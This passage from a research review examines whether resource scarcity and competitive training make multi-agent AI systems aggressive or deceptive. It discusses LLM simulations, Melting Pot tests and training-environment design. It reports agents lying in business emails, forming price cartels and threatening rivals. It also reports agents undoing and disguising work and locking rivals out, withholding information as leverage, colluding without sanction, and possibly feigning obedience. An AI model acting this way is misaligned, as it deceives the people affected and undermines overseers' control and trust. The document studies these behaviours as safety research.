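Food was scarce in all of these games, so they don't show how agents behave when it is plentiful. Even when agents needed the least food, the sixteen of them required 32 units per turn, and the sources grew only 24.

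In another game, Pasichnyk kept the food cost at 2 and added reproduction, with eight agents proposing to mate and eight choosing whether to accept. No agents attacked. The game also had a smaller map and let agents send messages, so it isn't clear which change mattered. Still, the large drop in violence at the same food cost is another sign that the cost alone explains little.

### GovSim and its successors

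Much of this work follows GovSim, the shared-fishery simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its agents often took too much, but communication helped them hold back. Mohammadi and Yavari describe several successors from 2025. In one, models played two classic games framed as moral choices, such as whether to pay for cleaner production, and tended to defect when their survival was at stake. Another staged contests between humans and robots under severe shortage, where prompts could greatly change the models' behavior.

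*Theory of Scene* (2026), which kept GovSim's pool at 100 units while adding agents, is the most recent of these successors and the closest to a test of crowding. Hansen and colleagues mention two other simulations of survival pressure. The pressure made agents in a debate contest so competitive that they did the task worse, but it led agents in a simulated society to form more cooperative structures.

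### Low stock and misleading emails

The prompts in most of these simulations draw attention to survival. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) instead examined shortages that arose in ordinary business. It analyzed 2,583 emails from 20 simulations, each covering a simulated year, in which language models ran competing vending machines at the same location. The instructions told agents to run their business profitably and didn't mention deception or collusion.

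The researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge the emails, and checked factual claims against the simulator's records. They counted 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to fix prices. About 65% of these emails contained false claims. Most false claims were about past payments or deliveries, and the agents may have been mistaken rather than lying. Summaries of the agent's reasoning were available for 131 of the emails with false claims, and the judge found no stated intention to mislead in any of these cases.

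Emails were more likely to be misaligned when the sender's stock was in the lowest quarter for that simulation (odds ratio 1.58, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 2.29). If 12% of emails were misaligned at normal stock levels, this ratio would mean about 18% were misaligned at low stock.

The result depends on which judge is used. The odds ratio was 1.36 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.31 with GPT-5.6 Terra, and neither was statistically distinguishable from no effect. When the researchers counted only emails on which all three judges agreed, the odds ratio fell to 1.10, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.70. The association remained significant when they used the judges' majority vote. The evidence favors a modest association, though one close to zero remains possible.

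Nobody assigned agents to run low on stock, so the association may not be causal. An agent that needs supplies has more reason to write about deliveries and payments, so it has more chances to get a fact wrong. Li and colleagues also can't tell whether agents misstated facts to obtain goods or simply checked less when they were busy. Low stock is also a private shortage, which an agent can end by ordering more from a supplier. The rivals competed for customers. Falling revenue is closer to losing that competition, and it showed no link with misaligned emails, but that test covered only 196 emails and could easily have missed a link.

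The other agent's recent emails mattered about as much as an agent's own stock. The odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high if at least one of the other agent's last five emails was misaligned, and this association held in every check the researchers made.

### The same world with different models

Other simulations keep the world the same and change the model. Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, published in May 2026, ran five copies of a simulated town with ten agents each, varying only the language model behind the agents. The agents in every copy had the same roles and the same rules against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. They lost energy over time and had to act to earn more.

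| Model | Crimes | What happened to the population |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 2 | All died within 7 days |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 183 | World ended after about 4 days |
| **Mixed models** | 352 | Seven agents died |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 683 | Crimes still rising at 15 days |

The GPT-5-mini agents are the most informative about shortage. They ran out of energy because they failed to do what was needed to earn it, and they died having committed almost no crimes. Severe need was evidently not enough to make this model steal. The Gemini and Grok populations each committed about 46 crimes a day, so Grok's total was lower mostly because its world ended sooner.

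The company says it ran each version several times with consistent overall results, but its figures come from one representative run. It didn't vary how easily agents could earn energy, so we can't tell whether the Gemini agents would have committed fewer crimes if energy had been easier to earn. Emergence AI also reports that agents run by Claude did commit crimes in the mixed town, where they had different neighbors under the same rules. This fits the reciprocity in the vending-machine emails.

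### Scarcity or conflicting goals

Agents can also sabotage one another when their assignments conflict. In a test from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same Claude model shared a server. Each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, the agents came to treat one another as hostile. They undid each other's work, disguised their own and in many runs locked the others out.

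Anthropic classes this as a problem of incompatible goals. It can also look like scarcity, since three agents wanted a place that only one version of the program could occupy. Two changes to the test would check each explanation separately. Giving each agent its own copy of the program to convert would remove the scarcity but leave the three target languages different. Giving all three agents the same target language would leave a single place but no reason to fight over it. Either change would probably end the conflict, which would mean that it required both a single place and opposed instructions. This wasn't a shortage in the everyday sense, because more computing power or a faster server would have made no difference.

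Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model, and the outcome again varied widely between models. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had already shut the others out. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

The same publication includes a test with a real limit on capacity, in which Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a system with finite bandwidth and no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times per second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. The agents that kept asking a shared server for more computing power than it could supply behaved similarly. Anthropic attributes the number of requests to similar agents all making the same choice. It didn't vary the bandwidth in this test either.

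### Withholding help that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) provides a useful baseline because its experiment involved no shortage. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. Sending a piece was free, and the sender kept its own copy, so the information was nonrival. The researchers told every agent to maximize the group's total revenue. If all agents asked for what they needed and answered every request, the group would complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

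Groups running Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% of that number, compared with 17% for o3 and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. To test whether agents were unwilling or unable, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered all requests automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could request information and use it. When the system made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. GPT-4.1-mini reached only 14% and 30% in the two tests, so inability partly explained its low score.

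The reasoning that o3 wrote before acting helps explain why it held back. In about 39% of these reasoning notes, it openly planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, calling one piece a "great bargaining chip". The simulation had no market and nothing to bargain for. This is probably the clearest case in these studies of a model borrowing a human story, since haggling makes sense when goods are scarce, but o3 applied it to information that was free.

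A payment of 10% of a task's value for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output. Hiding the other agents' earnings also helped some models. GPT-5-mini's output rose by about half, which suggests that comparing earnings had encouraged it to compete. But Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15%, perhaps because it had used the figures to coordinate.

Yadav and colleagues found uncooperative behavior even where no agent could gain from it. If agents behave the same way in a simulated shortage, researchers can't assume that the shortage caused it without a comparison simulation in which resources are plentiful.

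### The effect of shortage beside models and prompts

Four of these studies allow at least a rough comparison between the effects of supply, model and instructions.

| Study | Behavior | Effect of supply | Differences between models | Effect of instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mohammadi and Yavari** | Forbidden taps per run | 3.2 more on average, 11.6 at most | 0.1 to 36.0 in shortage | 27.5 fewer for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
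| **Hansen and colleagues** | Share of actions spent on donations | Up to 6 points with fewer jobs, 29 with cheaper tokens | 0% to 29% with the group goal | Up to 29 points |
| **Li and colleagues** | Odds of a misaligned email | 1.58 times as high with low stock | About 17 times as high in the worst model as in the best | Not tested |
| **Survival-instinct study** | Trials with an attack | No matching test with plenty | 0% to 83% | 67 points lower for GPT-4o |

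The comparison slightly understates the relative effect of supply, because the gap between the best and worst of a dozen models will be large even if most of them behave alike. Using all the models avoids this problem. Mohammadi and Yavari's results consist of 33 averages, for eleven models at three supply levels. A standard analysis of variance attributes about 96% of the variation among these averages to the model, about 1% to supply, and the remaining 3% to differences in how the models respond to supply.

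The overall effect was small, but it varied between models. Four models tapped the grid at least 18 times per run when resources were abundant, and 3 to 12 more times per run in shortage. For the other seven, the number of taps per run changed by fewer than 2. Shortage seems to have strengthened a tendency that some models already had.

This is very different from Gathering, where the regrowth rate could determine whether agents fought at all. Those agents began with random behavior and learned almost everything they did from the payoffs in their world, whereas language models have learned most of their behavior before the simulation starts. An operator who wants peaceful agents in a short-lived shortage would therefore probably gain more from choosing the model and its instructions carefully than from adding supplies. But how much supply matters also depends on how severe the shortage is,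 and none of the studies that deliberately varied supply used a model close to today's best.

### What a sound experiment would need

A better experiment would first confirm that resources are scarce in its simulated world. The researcher would calculate how much the agents could use, then set one supply clearly above that amount and others below it, keeping the map, population and wording the same. Two of the simulations above don't allow this comparison, because the Energy Society always had a job for everyone and the Survival Arena never had enough food.

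It would also need many more trials. If a model attacks in 50% of trials in shortage and 30% in plenty, a researcher needs about 93 trials in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The survival-instinct study appears to have had six. Researchers should also report attacks and trades per agent and per turn, so that agents don't look more peaceful just because early deaths left fewer of them to attack.

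Researchers should then repeat the same trials with different wording. One version could describe the world as a fight for survival, and another could present identical rules as an exercise in moving numbers between accounts. If a model takes from its neighbor in the first version but not in the second, the wording explains much of its behavior.

The most informative control would give the attacker its victim's energy in half of the trials and make that energy disappear in the other half. An agent that responds to incentives should attack only when it would gain energy, so one that still attacks when it would gain nothing is more likely to be imitating stories about desperate people.

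## Whether competitive habits learned in training persist

Changing training environments to make AI systems safer depends on habits that last after training. If agents react only to the conditions around them, training them in a peaceful environment will not keep them peaceful elsewhere. There would be little reason to avoid training agents in scarcity unless they stayed competitive when resources were plentiful, and agents trained to cooperate would have to keep doing so even when it put them at a disadvantage.

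Simulations that describe a shortage to an already trained language model can't settle this.

### Switching worlds after training

The most direct test is to train one group of agents in plenty and another in shortage, stop all learning, and test both groups in both worlds. In the orchard, the results might look like this invented example, which gives shots per 100 steps:

| | Tested in plenty | Tested in shortage |
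|---|---|---|
| **Trained in plenty** | 1 | 4 |
| **Trained in shortage** | 6 | 12 |

Agents trained with scarce apples fire half as often once apples are plentiful, so they are partly reacting to the supply. But they still fire six times as often as agents trained with plentiful apples, and that difference comes from habits learned in training. Without the agents trained with plentiful apples for comparison, the experimenter would see only the firing rate drop from 12 to 6 and might conclude that a plentiful supply is enough to calm agents down.

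The choice of partners in the test matters as much as the amount of food. If agents trained in shortage play one another, each may fire mostly because the others do, so both groups should face the same partners, such as programs that never fire. It would also help to count shots aimed at a rival separately from other shots, because a network that has never seen a full orchard may act erratically in one.

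Letting the agents resume learning afterwards would show how long the habit lasts. A habit that disappears after a few thousand training steps hardly matters in a robot that keeps learning, but it could last indefinitely in a system whose network stays fixed after release.

Some earlier experiments partly tested whether competitive habits persist. The payoff matrices for Gathering compared policies trained under different conditions, but they recorded apples collected rather than shots fired. In Neural MMO and the clam game, movement habits learned at one population density persisted at another, but agents in those worlds could not attack.

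### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

Other agents are part of an agent's environment, so replacing them also tests what it has learned. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents about 85 tests built on this principle. Each test combines a "substrate" (the map, objects and rules) with a background population of agents trained in advance. The agents under test train in the same substrate, but only with one another. They first meet the background agents in the test, when they can no longer learn, and are scored on their own average return.

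In some tests, a few strangers join a majority of familiar agents. In others, one or a few agents visit a group of strangers. In a third kind, every agent is a copy of a single policy, to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way. Melting Pot 2.0 later expanded the collection, and researchers competed on it at the 2023 NeurIPS conference.

In Territory: Rooms, one of the original worlds, each of nine agents starts in its own room. The background agents received the game's ordinary reward, but they trained alongside others that the designers had rewarded for extreme aggression. According to Leibo and colleagues, the background agents became fairly aggressive themselves while still focusing mainly on claiming territory. Aggressive neighbors had made them aggressive without any special reward for it, and the tests depend on their staying that way among unfamiliar agents. The description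 doesn't include a count of their shots.

The researchers also trained some agents directly in each test, to compare them with agents new to it. The table gives the average return in Territory: Rooms for three learning algorithms, A3C, OPRE and V-MPO. The agents trained in the tests also used A3C.

| | Among themselves | With one aggressor and seven of their own | Alone with eight aggressors |
|---|---|---|---|
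| **A3C** | 236.3 | 186.4 | 27.3 |
| **OPRE** | 220.3 | 158.0 | 6.2 |
| **V-MPO** | 54.4 | 128.0 | 5.7 |
| **Trained in the test itself** | – | 203.8 | 273.4 |
| **Random actions** | 10.4 | 9.1 | 1.8 |

The A3C agents lost about a fifth of their return when one aggressor joined them. A single A3C agent placed among eight aggressors earned a tenth as much as an agent that had trained in that setting. The map and the learning algorithm were the same, so the difference came from the agents they had trained with.

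Leibo and colleagues warn that a population which divides the rooms fairly but has forgotten how to defend itself will do much worse against an aggressor. Returns alone can't confirm that this happened, because a peaceful agent and one that fights badly can both earn very little. The V-MPO agents earned little even among themselves, so they may never have settled on a peaceful division, and they did no better among aggressors. A lone visitor also needs more than defense, since its best approach is often to wait for the aggressors to fight and then claim the territory of those removed.

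### Cooperative agents under pressure

Leibo and colleagues trained a second version of each algorithm on the group's average reward. These agents often did very well together but lost most of their advantage when unfamiliar, less cooperative agents joined them. The table compares the two versions of V-MPO in a Prisoner's Dilemma world and in the open orchard of the commons game.

| | Trained on own reward | Trained on shared reward |
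|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, among themselves** | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, with two defectors among eight agents** | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| **Orchard, among themselves** | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| **Orchard, with two aggressive harvesters among sixteen agents** | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| **Orchard, with six aggressive harvesters among sixteen agents** | 15.9 | 13.4 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma world, an agent that cooperates with a defector gets nothing from the encounter and then sits out 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. This helps explain how two defectors could eliminate most of the other six agents' returns. In the orchard, part of the loss must come from the strangers stripping patches, regardless of what the cooperative agents did.

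Leibo and colleagues attribute similar failures in other worlds to agents having learned only to cooperate, which left them open to exploitation. They also found that background agents, which the trained agents had never met, earned more on average alongside agents trained on shared reward than alongside agents trained on their individual rewards. This is good evidence that cooperative habits carried over to unfamiliar partners, even though the habits often hurt the agents that had them.

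### Training language models to win an audience

Language models can also pick up habits from competition if it changes their weights. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different personalities who chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the message most of the audience preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

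GPT-4o checked each model's messages about new products, candidates and stories. These are the percentages with each problem before and after training with text feedback:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misrepresentation in sales** | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| **Disinformation in elections** | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| **Populism in elections** | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
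| **Disinformation on social media** | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| **Encouraging harmful behavior on social media** | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

The paper's summary reports relative increases of 188.6% in disinformation on social media and 7.5% in engagement, which sound much larger than the absolute changes. The share of Qwen's posts with disinformation rose by about 3 percentage points, and the trained model won 57.5% of contests against the original.

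The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism. But these pairs combine results from different training runs. The Llama run that gained 6.3% in sales raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, and the Llama run that gained 4.9% in votes raised disinformation by 26.2% and populism by 8.5%. The general pattern still holds, since problems increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem.

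The exception is Llama on social media, where posts became more popular while disinformation fell, so falsehood was not necessary for success. It was not a reliable way to succeed either. After training with text feedback, Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products 40% more often but won only 50.5% of contests.

The changes appeared on material the models hadn't trained on, even though the models were told to stay truthful, so they reflect a learned habit, at least within the same kind of task. Asking a trained model to write a safety leaflet for one of the products would test whether the habit extends beyond selling. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change came from the audience's preferences and how much from the extra training.

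### Whether a limited audience is scarcity

An audience's choices are scarce in the same sense as apples. Two messages could use 40 choices from an audience of 20 people, but each person chooses only one message, so only 20 choices are available. The choices are also rival, since a vote for one message can't also go to the other.

El and Zou always used two messages and twenty people, though, so their results can't show what a shortage of attention adds. The two messages in training also came from the same model, so the model didn't lose to a rival when one message beat the other. The messages competed for a place in the training data, much as the robots' genomes competed for places in the next generation. Developers apply similar pressure when they train a chatbot on whichever of two answers users prefer, even if their company has no rivals.

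To test the effect of scarcity, the researchers could let each person approve both messages, one or neither, and train on every approved message. A message could then succeed without displacing another. If deception rose just as much, the cause would be the effort to please an audience, and adding customers wouldn't reduce it.

### A strategy written into the prompt

Agents can also adapt to competition without any change to their networks. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two language-model agents bid for the same contract. GPT-4o played the client, who saw only what the bidders said, and a separate copy of GPT-4o checked the bidders' statements against their private profiles. After one session, an agent reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions.

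The researchers wrote 50 scenarios. In the one they describe in detail, a client wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder meets the budget but needs 21 days, while the other meets the deadline but charges $6,500. Neither can honestly promise both, so each bidder has a strong reason to lie before it learns anything.

When the prompt didn't mention deception, the six models told at least one falsehood in 88% of sessions on average. After they revised their instructions, this rose to 94%, the share of turns containing a falsehood rose from 48% to 63%, and the average win rate rose from 6% to 37%.

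The starting figures in these comparisons are the same as those for bids with only one turn per session. With one turn, the share of sessions containing a falsehood must equal the share of turns containing one, but the reported averages are 88% and 48%, so at least one of them can't follow the stated definition. The two bidders' starting win rates also add up to 16% at most, as if the client usually chose nobody, whereas in sessions with several turns they add up to 100%. If the revised agents bid over several turns, some of their improvement may come from the change of format.

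Ying and colleagues then tested whether a strategy developed in one scenario worked in nine others. They used three models and told each that deception was allowed. Without revised instructions, the agents won 11% to 22% of the new contests. After revising under a prompt that encouraged deception, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max won every new contest. Qwen3-Max won 67% after revising under a prompt that encouraged honesty.

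Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers better than honesty. The difference is suggestive, but these rates are all multiples of one-ninth, so each may come from very few contests. The honesty prompt also didn't make the agents honest. Under it, Gemini and the third model, Kimi K2, made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four after revising without guidance. They made these claims in fewer turns.

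In this experiment, the habit carries over to new contracts because it is written into the agent's revised instructions, and an operator could remove it by restoring the old ones. In each of the nine new scenarios, the agents were again competing for a single contract. A test with enough work for both bidders would show whether they still lie when neither has to beat the other.

### Removing training against adversaries

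A change to a commercial model offers some evidence about habits in a much more capable system. Claude Opus 4.8's predecessor was trained in part on business skills and resistance to adversarial agents. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8 after finding that it had contributed to misbehavior.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that models with this training lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated vending-machine business, and that the behavior disappeared when Anthropic removed the training. However, Andon Labs, which runs the simulation, found that the new model still formed price cartels, though fewer than earlier models, and that it earned less (*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, 2026).

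The removal seems to have had another drawback. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the model's published safety tests, notes that the model did somewhat worse in adversarial situations, probably because of the missing training. Similarly, in Territory: Rooms, a visitor that had practiced among peaceful agents was unprepared for aggressors. Removing every opponent from training is not enough to make agents both harmless and hard to exploit.

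Successive models differ in many ways, and Anthropic removed the business training and the adversarial training together, so the comparison doesn't show which one mattered. The improvement also didn't last in later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the next release, Claude Fable 5, as a step back toward the earlier behavior.

### When cooperation generalizes too far

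Cooperative training may also leave habits that developers don't want. In 2026, OpenAI reported that some agents meant to work in isolation had found unsanctioned ways to collaborate. It attributed this to generalization from multi-agent training.

One hypothesis is that shared team rewards teach agents to give up their own score for the group. Suppose each agent's reward in training is

(1 − τ) × own score + τ × team average

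where τ is a number between 0 and 1. OpenAI used a weight like this, which it called "team spirit", when it trained agents to play the video game Dota 2.

Suppose five agents each have a 20% chance of solving their own task. If one of them stops working on its task to gather information for the others, it scores zero, but the other four each have a 40% chance. The team's average score rises from 0.20 to 0.32. The helper's expected reward is 0.32τ instead of 0.20, so training favors the sacrifice when τ is above 0.625. If the habit persists, the agent may make the same sacrifice later in a test that scores every agent separately, where it gains nothing by helping.

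Agents might instead be following instructions they find in their surroundings. In many systems, a coordinating agent divides a task among subagents. If developers reward subagents when the coordinator succeeds, a subagent can do well by carrying out its part without working out how the group benefits. It might later treat a message from any other agent as an assignment. It would then appear to be making a sacrifice, even though it had never learned to value the group's score.

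Anderson's account gives this explanation some support. OpenAI believes that training agents as subagents is an important reason they defer to others, and Anderson adds that public information about the leading companies shows only this kind of multi-agent training. Companies don't publish everything about their training, so this doesn't rule out team rewards. Both explanations could also be true.

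Researchers could test whether an agent has learned to follow instructions or to raise the team's score by varying the request and the benefit separately. If it has learned to follow instructions, it should help when another agent asks, even if the help is useless. An agent that has learned to raise the team's score should ignore a useless request but help without being asked when the benefit is large. The difference matters for safety because anyone who can leave a message where agents will read it could redirect an agent that has learned to follow instructions.

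### How far persistence has been shown

The evidence for persistence is strongest for small reinforcement-learning agents that have stopped learning. Their habits carried over to new partners and new population densities, often even when the habits harmed the agents. The language models that El and Zou trained also kept new habits, but only in tasks like those they were trained on. Agents that rewrite their instructions keep a strategy as long as it stays in those instructions.

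None of these experiments trained agents under scarcity, then kept their partners the same and counted their attacks when resources were plentiful. They also don't show whether competitive habits would survive the further training that companies normally give a model before release. A developer has good reason to expect a habit to last when the new setting resembles the old one and the agent has stopped learning. But it is still a guess whether a model trained to fight over apples, votes or contracts will also compete where there is enough for everyone.

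## Changing the training environment to make agents safer

A developer who wants peaceful agents could train them in a world where fighting doesn't pay, instead of correcting them after they have learned to fight. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The environment in which agents train shapes their dispositions.
2. Those dispositions carry over to the settings where people use the agents.
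3. Designers can change the conditions that matter.
4. The changes don't cost too much capability or realism.

Experiments with small agents support the first premise well. The second has some support, mostly from tests that closely resembled the agents' training. Whether the other two hold depends on which condition a designer changes and on how companies train agents.

### Where the argument comes from

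The AI researcher Richard Ngo made an early version of the argument in 2020. In *Multi-agent safety*, he imagines agents that compete for virtual food in a large simulated world. The food is unimportant in itself, but researchers would use the competition to develop general skills, such as communicating and forming coalitions. They would then train the agents briefly for real jobs.

Ngo worried that amassing resources might become a lasting goal for an agent, because it would help in nearly every situation during the long competitive stage. If developers later trained the agent to run a company without hoarding, it could give up the goal, or it could behave well only until it had more power. Ngo thought the agent was more likely to pretend to obey, because that takes just one extra inference, while giving up the goal means undoing a long period of reinforcement.

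Ngo proposed putting human instructions into the simulated world, rewarding agents heavily for following them, and often making the instructions conflict with the agents' other goals. One commenter objected that agents might obey only because obedience helped them survive and gather resources, which would leave the original problem in place. Ngo shared the concern but hoped instructions would work better if they began early, perhaps a fifth of the way through training instead of at the end. *Shaping safer goals*, the introduction to Ngo's series of posts, calls all the proposals in the series "speculative brainstorming".

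Later statements express more confidence in the method. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that competition could select for aggression, deception or spite, for example when developers rank agents against one another or tell several of them to gain control of one limited resource. It calls careful design of training environments a promising way to control behavior, but lists whether the effects of such training survive fine-tuning as a largely unanswered question.

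In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) expect developers to change training environments to give agents more durable dispositions. Agents that work with less supervision will meet partners whose goals only partly match their own, and a model whose behavior shifts with every prompt is poorly suited to working with them.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Mini defected 33 times as often as GPT-4o Mini, an older model it might replace. The paper suggests that training choices shape how readily models cooperate, though nobody designed or currently monitors these tendencies.

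It is unclear how long such dispositions last in language models. In *You Only Align Once* (2026), a model trained on one cooperation game had a 91.5% success rate in Sugarscape trades, compared with 21.6% for the unmodified model, although both had instructions to exploit others. But Perrault and Wilder found that changing how a prompt framed the task could dramatically change a model's behavior.

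### How companies train agents together

In Ngo's scenario, agents first learn by competing and are later trained to do jobs. Language models are trained on text first, and any training alongside other agents comes later, so competition has less chance to shape their basic habits.

Until recently, there was little multi-agent training to redesign. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, published in August 2025 by the research organization Epoch AI, reported that many multi-agent language model systems relied on elaborate prompts. For example, Claude Research had fixed roles for searching and for citations, and its prompt specified how many agents to start. Epoch AI expected that, within a year or two, there would be major announcements of models trained to coordinate.

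Some companies have since trained models to coordinate other agents. *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* describes how Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 learned through reinforcement learning to split tasks among sub-agents. Sakana AI's *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to direct a team of larger ones. It sends a simple factual question to a single model but assembles planners, coders and verifiers for a hard programming problem.

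Both projects teach a manager to use helpers, rather than teaching rivals to share a limited supply. However, designers can still adjust conditions in them, such as how many sub-agents can use the same tool at once.

### What a designer can change

The table shows how strong the evidence is that each change affects agents' behavior in the environment where the designer makes it. The ratings don't cover whether the effect lasts in other environments.

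| Change | Expected effect | Mechanism | Evidence | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Increase supply** | Fewer attacks | Removing a rival adds nothing to the harvest | Strong for small learning agents, weak for language models | Agents get no practice with shortage |
| **Reduce the number of agents** | Less overharvesting | Each agent bears more of the damage it does | Moderate, because experiments also changed the supply per agent | Agents explore less |
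| **Increase capacity** | Fewer overloads | Peaks in demand fit | Moderate, and only if agents choose independently | Idle capacity, and herding goes unnoticed |
| **Remove or penalize attacks** | Fewer attacks | Attacking becomes impossible or costs more | Strong for removal; penalties need testing | Overharvesting, and no practice in defense |
| **Open up boundaries** | Less lasting inequality | No agent can hold a rich area alone | Strong, but from one game | Nobody has a private reason to spare the stock |
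| **Share rewards** | More restraint and fewer attacks | A rival's loss becomes partly the agent's own | Strong for small learning agents | Outsiders can exploit the agents |
| **Hide recent demand** | Less herding | Agents stop reacting to the same signal | Weak, from one test | Agents can't respond to real changes in demand |

Researchers who breed agents can also change which ones they compare when choosing parents, as the robots with blue lights showed.

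Hiding information isn't always the right choice. The request counts in the two-server test gave every agent the same cue to switch servers. But agents that harvest a regrowing stock may need to see how much is left before they can learn to hold back.

A single change can also make things worse. Removing the beam from the commons game ended the shooting but increased overharvesting. A small increase in supply could encourage fighting, because the gain from attacking in the toy model of Gathering is largest when supply is moderate.

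Combining changes can work better. Suppose each agent in the toy model receives its own apples plus a fraction w of its rival's. Attacking then pays only if the attacker's gain is greater than w times the victim's loss. These are the results for one 30-step attack on a peaceful rival:

| Supply per step | Attacker's gain | Victim's loss | Value of w at which attacking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
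| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.05 |

At a supply of 0.5 or less, an attack only moves apples from one agent to the other, so only complete sharing removes the incentive to attack. At 0.7, an attack leaves some of the victim's apples unpicked, so a quarter share is enough even though apples are still scarce. A designer could therefore get peaceful agents with a moderate supply and moderate sharing.

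### Twenty agents and six compute slots

Capacity looks like the easiest condition to set, because a designer can calculate how much is needed. Suppose 20 agents each request a compute slot with probability 0.3 in every round, so that average demand is 6. If the agents decide independently, the overload rate can be calculated with the same formula as for the seven agents in Johnson's game. With six slots, the system overloads in 39% of rounds. With nine, it overloads in about 5%, but around three of the nine slots are idle in an average round, compared with fewer than one of the six.

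Now suppose the agents all read the same status report before deciding. Each agent requests a slot with probability 0.1 in the half of rounds when the report is discouraging, and 0.5 in the half when it is encouraging. Each agent still requests a slot 30% of the time overall, but the overload rates are very different. The last row shows what happens if all 20 agents always make the same choice as each other.

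| | 6 slots | 9 slots | 12 slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent agents** | 39% | 5% | 0.1% |
| **Agents that read the same report** | 47% | 29% | 7% |
| **Agents that always choose alike** | 30% | 30% | 30% |

When agents choose independently, their choices partly cancel out, so demand has a standard deviation of about 2 requests. The shared report raises this to 4.4 because it moves all the agents in the same direction. With the report, the designer would need 13 slots to keep overloads below 5%. If the agents always made the same choice, the designer would need 20 slots to prevent overloads.

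Herding is also hard to notice at six slots because identical agents overload the system less often than independent ones, though their overloads are more severe. A designer who counted only the number of overloads might expect nine slots to solve the problem.

Learning can also cancel the benefit of adding slots. Extra slots make each request more likely to succeed, so agents may learn to request them more often. If each agent requests a slot 45% of the time, nine slots are overloaded in 41% of rounds, slightly more often than six were before.

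The designer could prevent overload with a rota that assigns the six slots to different agents each round. Each agent would still get a slot in 30% of rounds, but an agent with urgent work might have to wait while another's slot goes unused.

### Changing the rules instead of the supply

*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes environment design, which changes the agents' surroundings, from mechanism design, which changes the rules of the game. The rota changes the rules. The best evidence for how much rules can do comes from the experiment, mentioned in the discussion of territories, in which an AI system divided a common pool among four people. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results.

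The pool starts at its maximum of 200 flowers. In each round, a manager hands out flowers and the players decide how many to return. Returned flowers grow by 40% and go back into the pool. The players earn money for the ones they keep. If the manager hands out all 200, the players can keep about 57 between them and still refill the pool, because the other 143 grow back to 200.

Koster and colleagues compared the AI manager with three fixed rules. The equal rule gave every player a quarter of the pool. The proportional rule divided the pool according to what each player had returned in the previous round, and the mixed rule averaged the two.

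The rule determines what a player gains by returning a flower. Each returned flower becomes 1.4 in the pool. Under the equal rule, the player who returned it gets back a quarter of that, or 0.35. Under the proportional rule, the player gets back the full 1.4, as long as the pool is below its maximum. But under this rule, a player who returns nothing receives nothing in the next round, so they have nothing to return and are permanently out of the game.

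To train the AI manager, the researchers first recorded people playing under various rules and trained neural networks to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to train the manager on these simulated players. Its reward was the total number of flowers the players kept. In the first experiment, 160 new groups of four people played 40 rounds each, with 40 groups under each manager or rule.

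| | Pool lasted with at least one active player | Pool lasted with all four active |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal rule** | 5% | 5% |
| **Mixed rule** | 30% | 30% |
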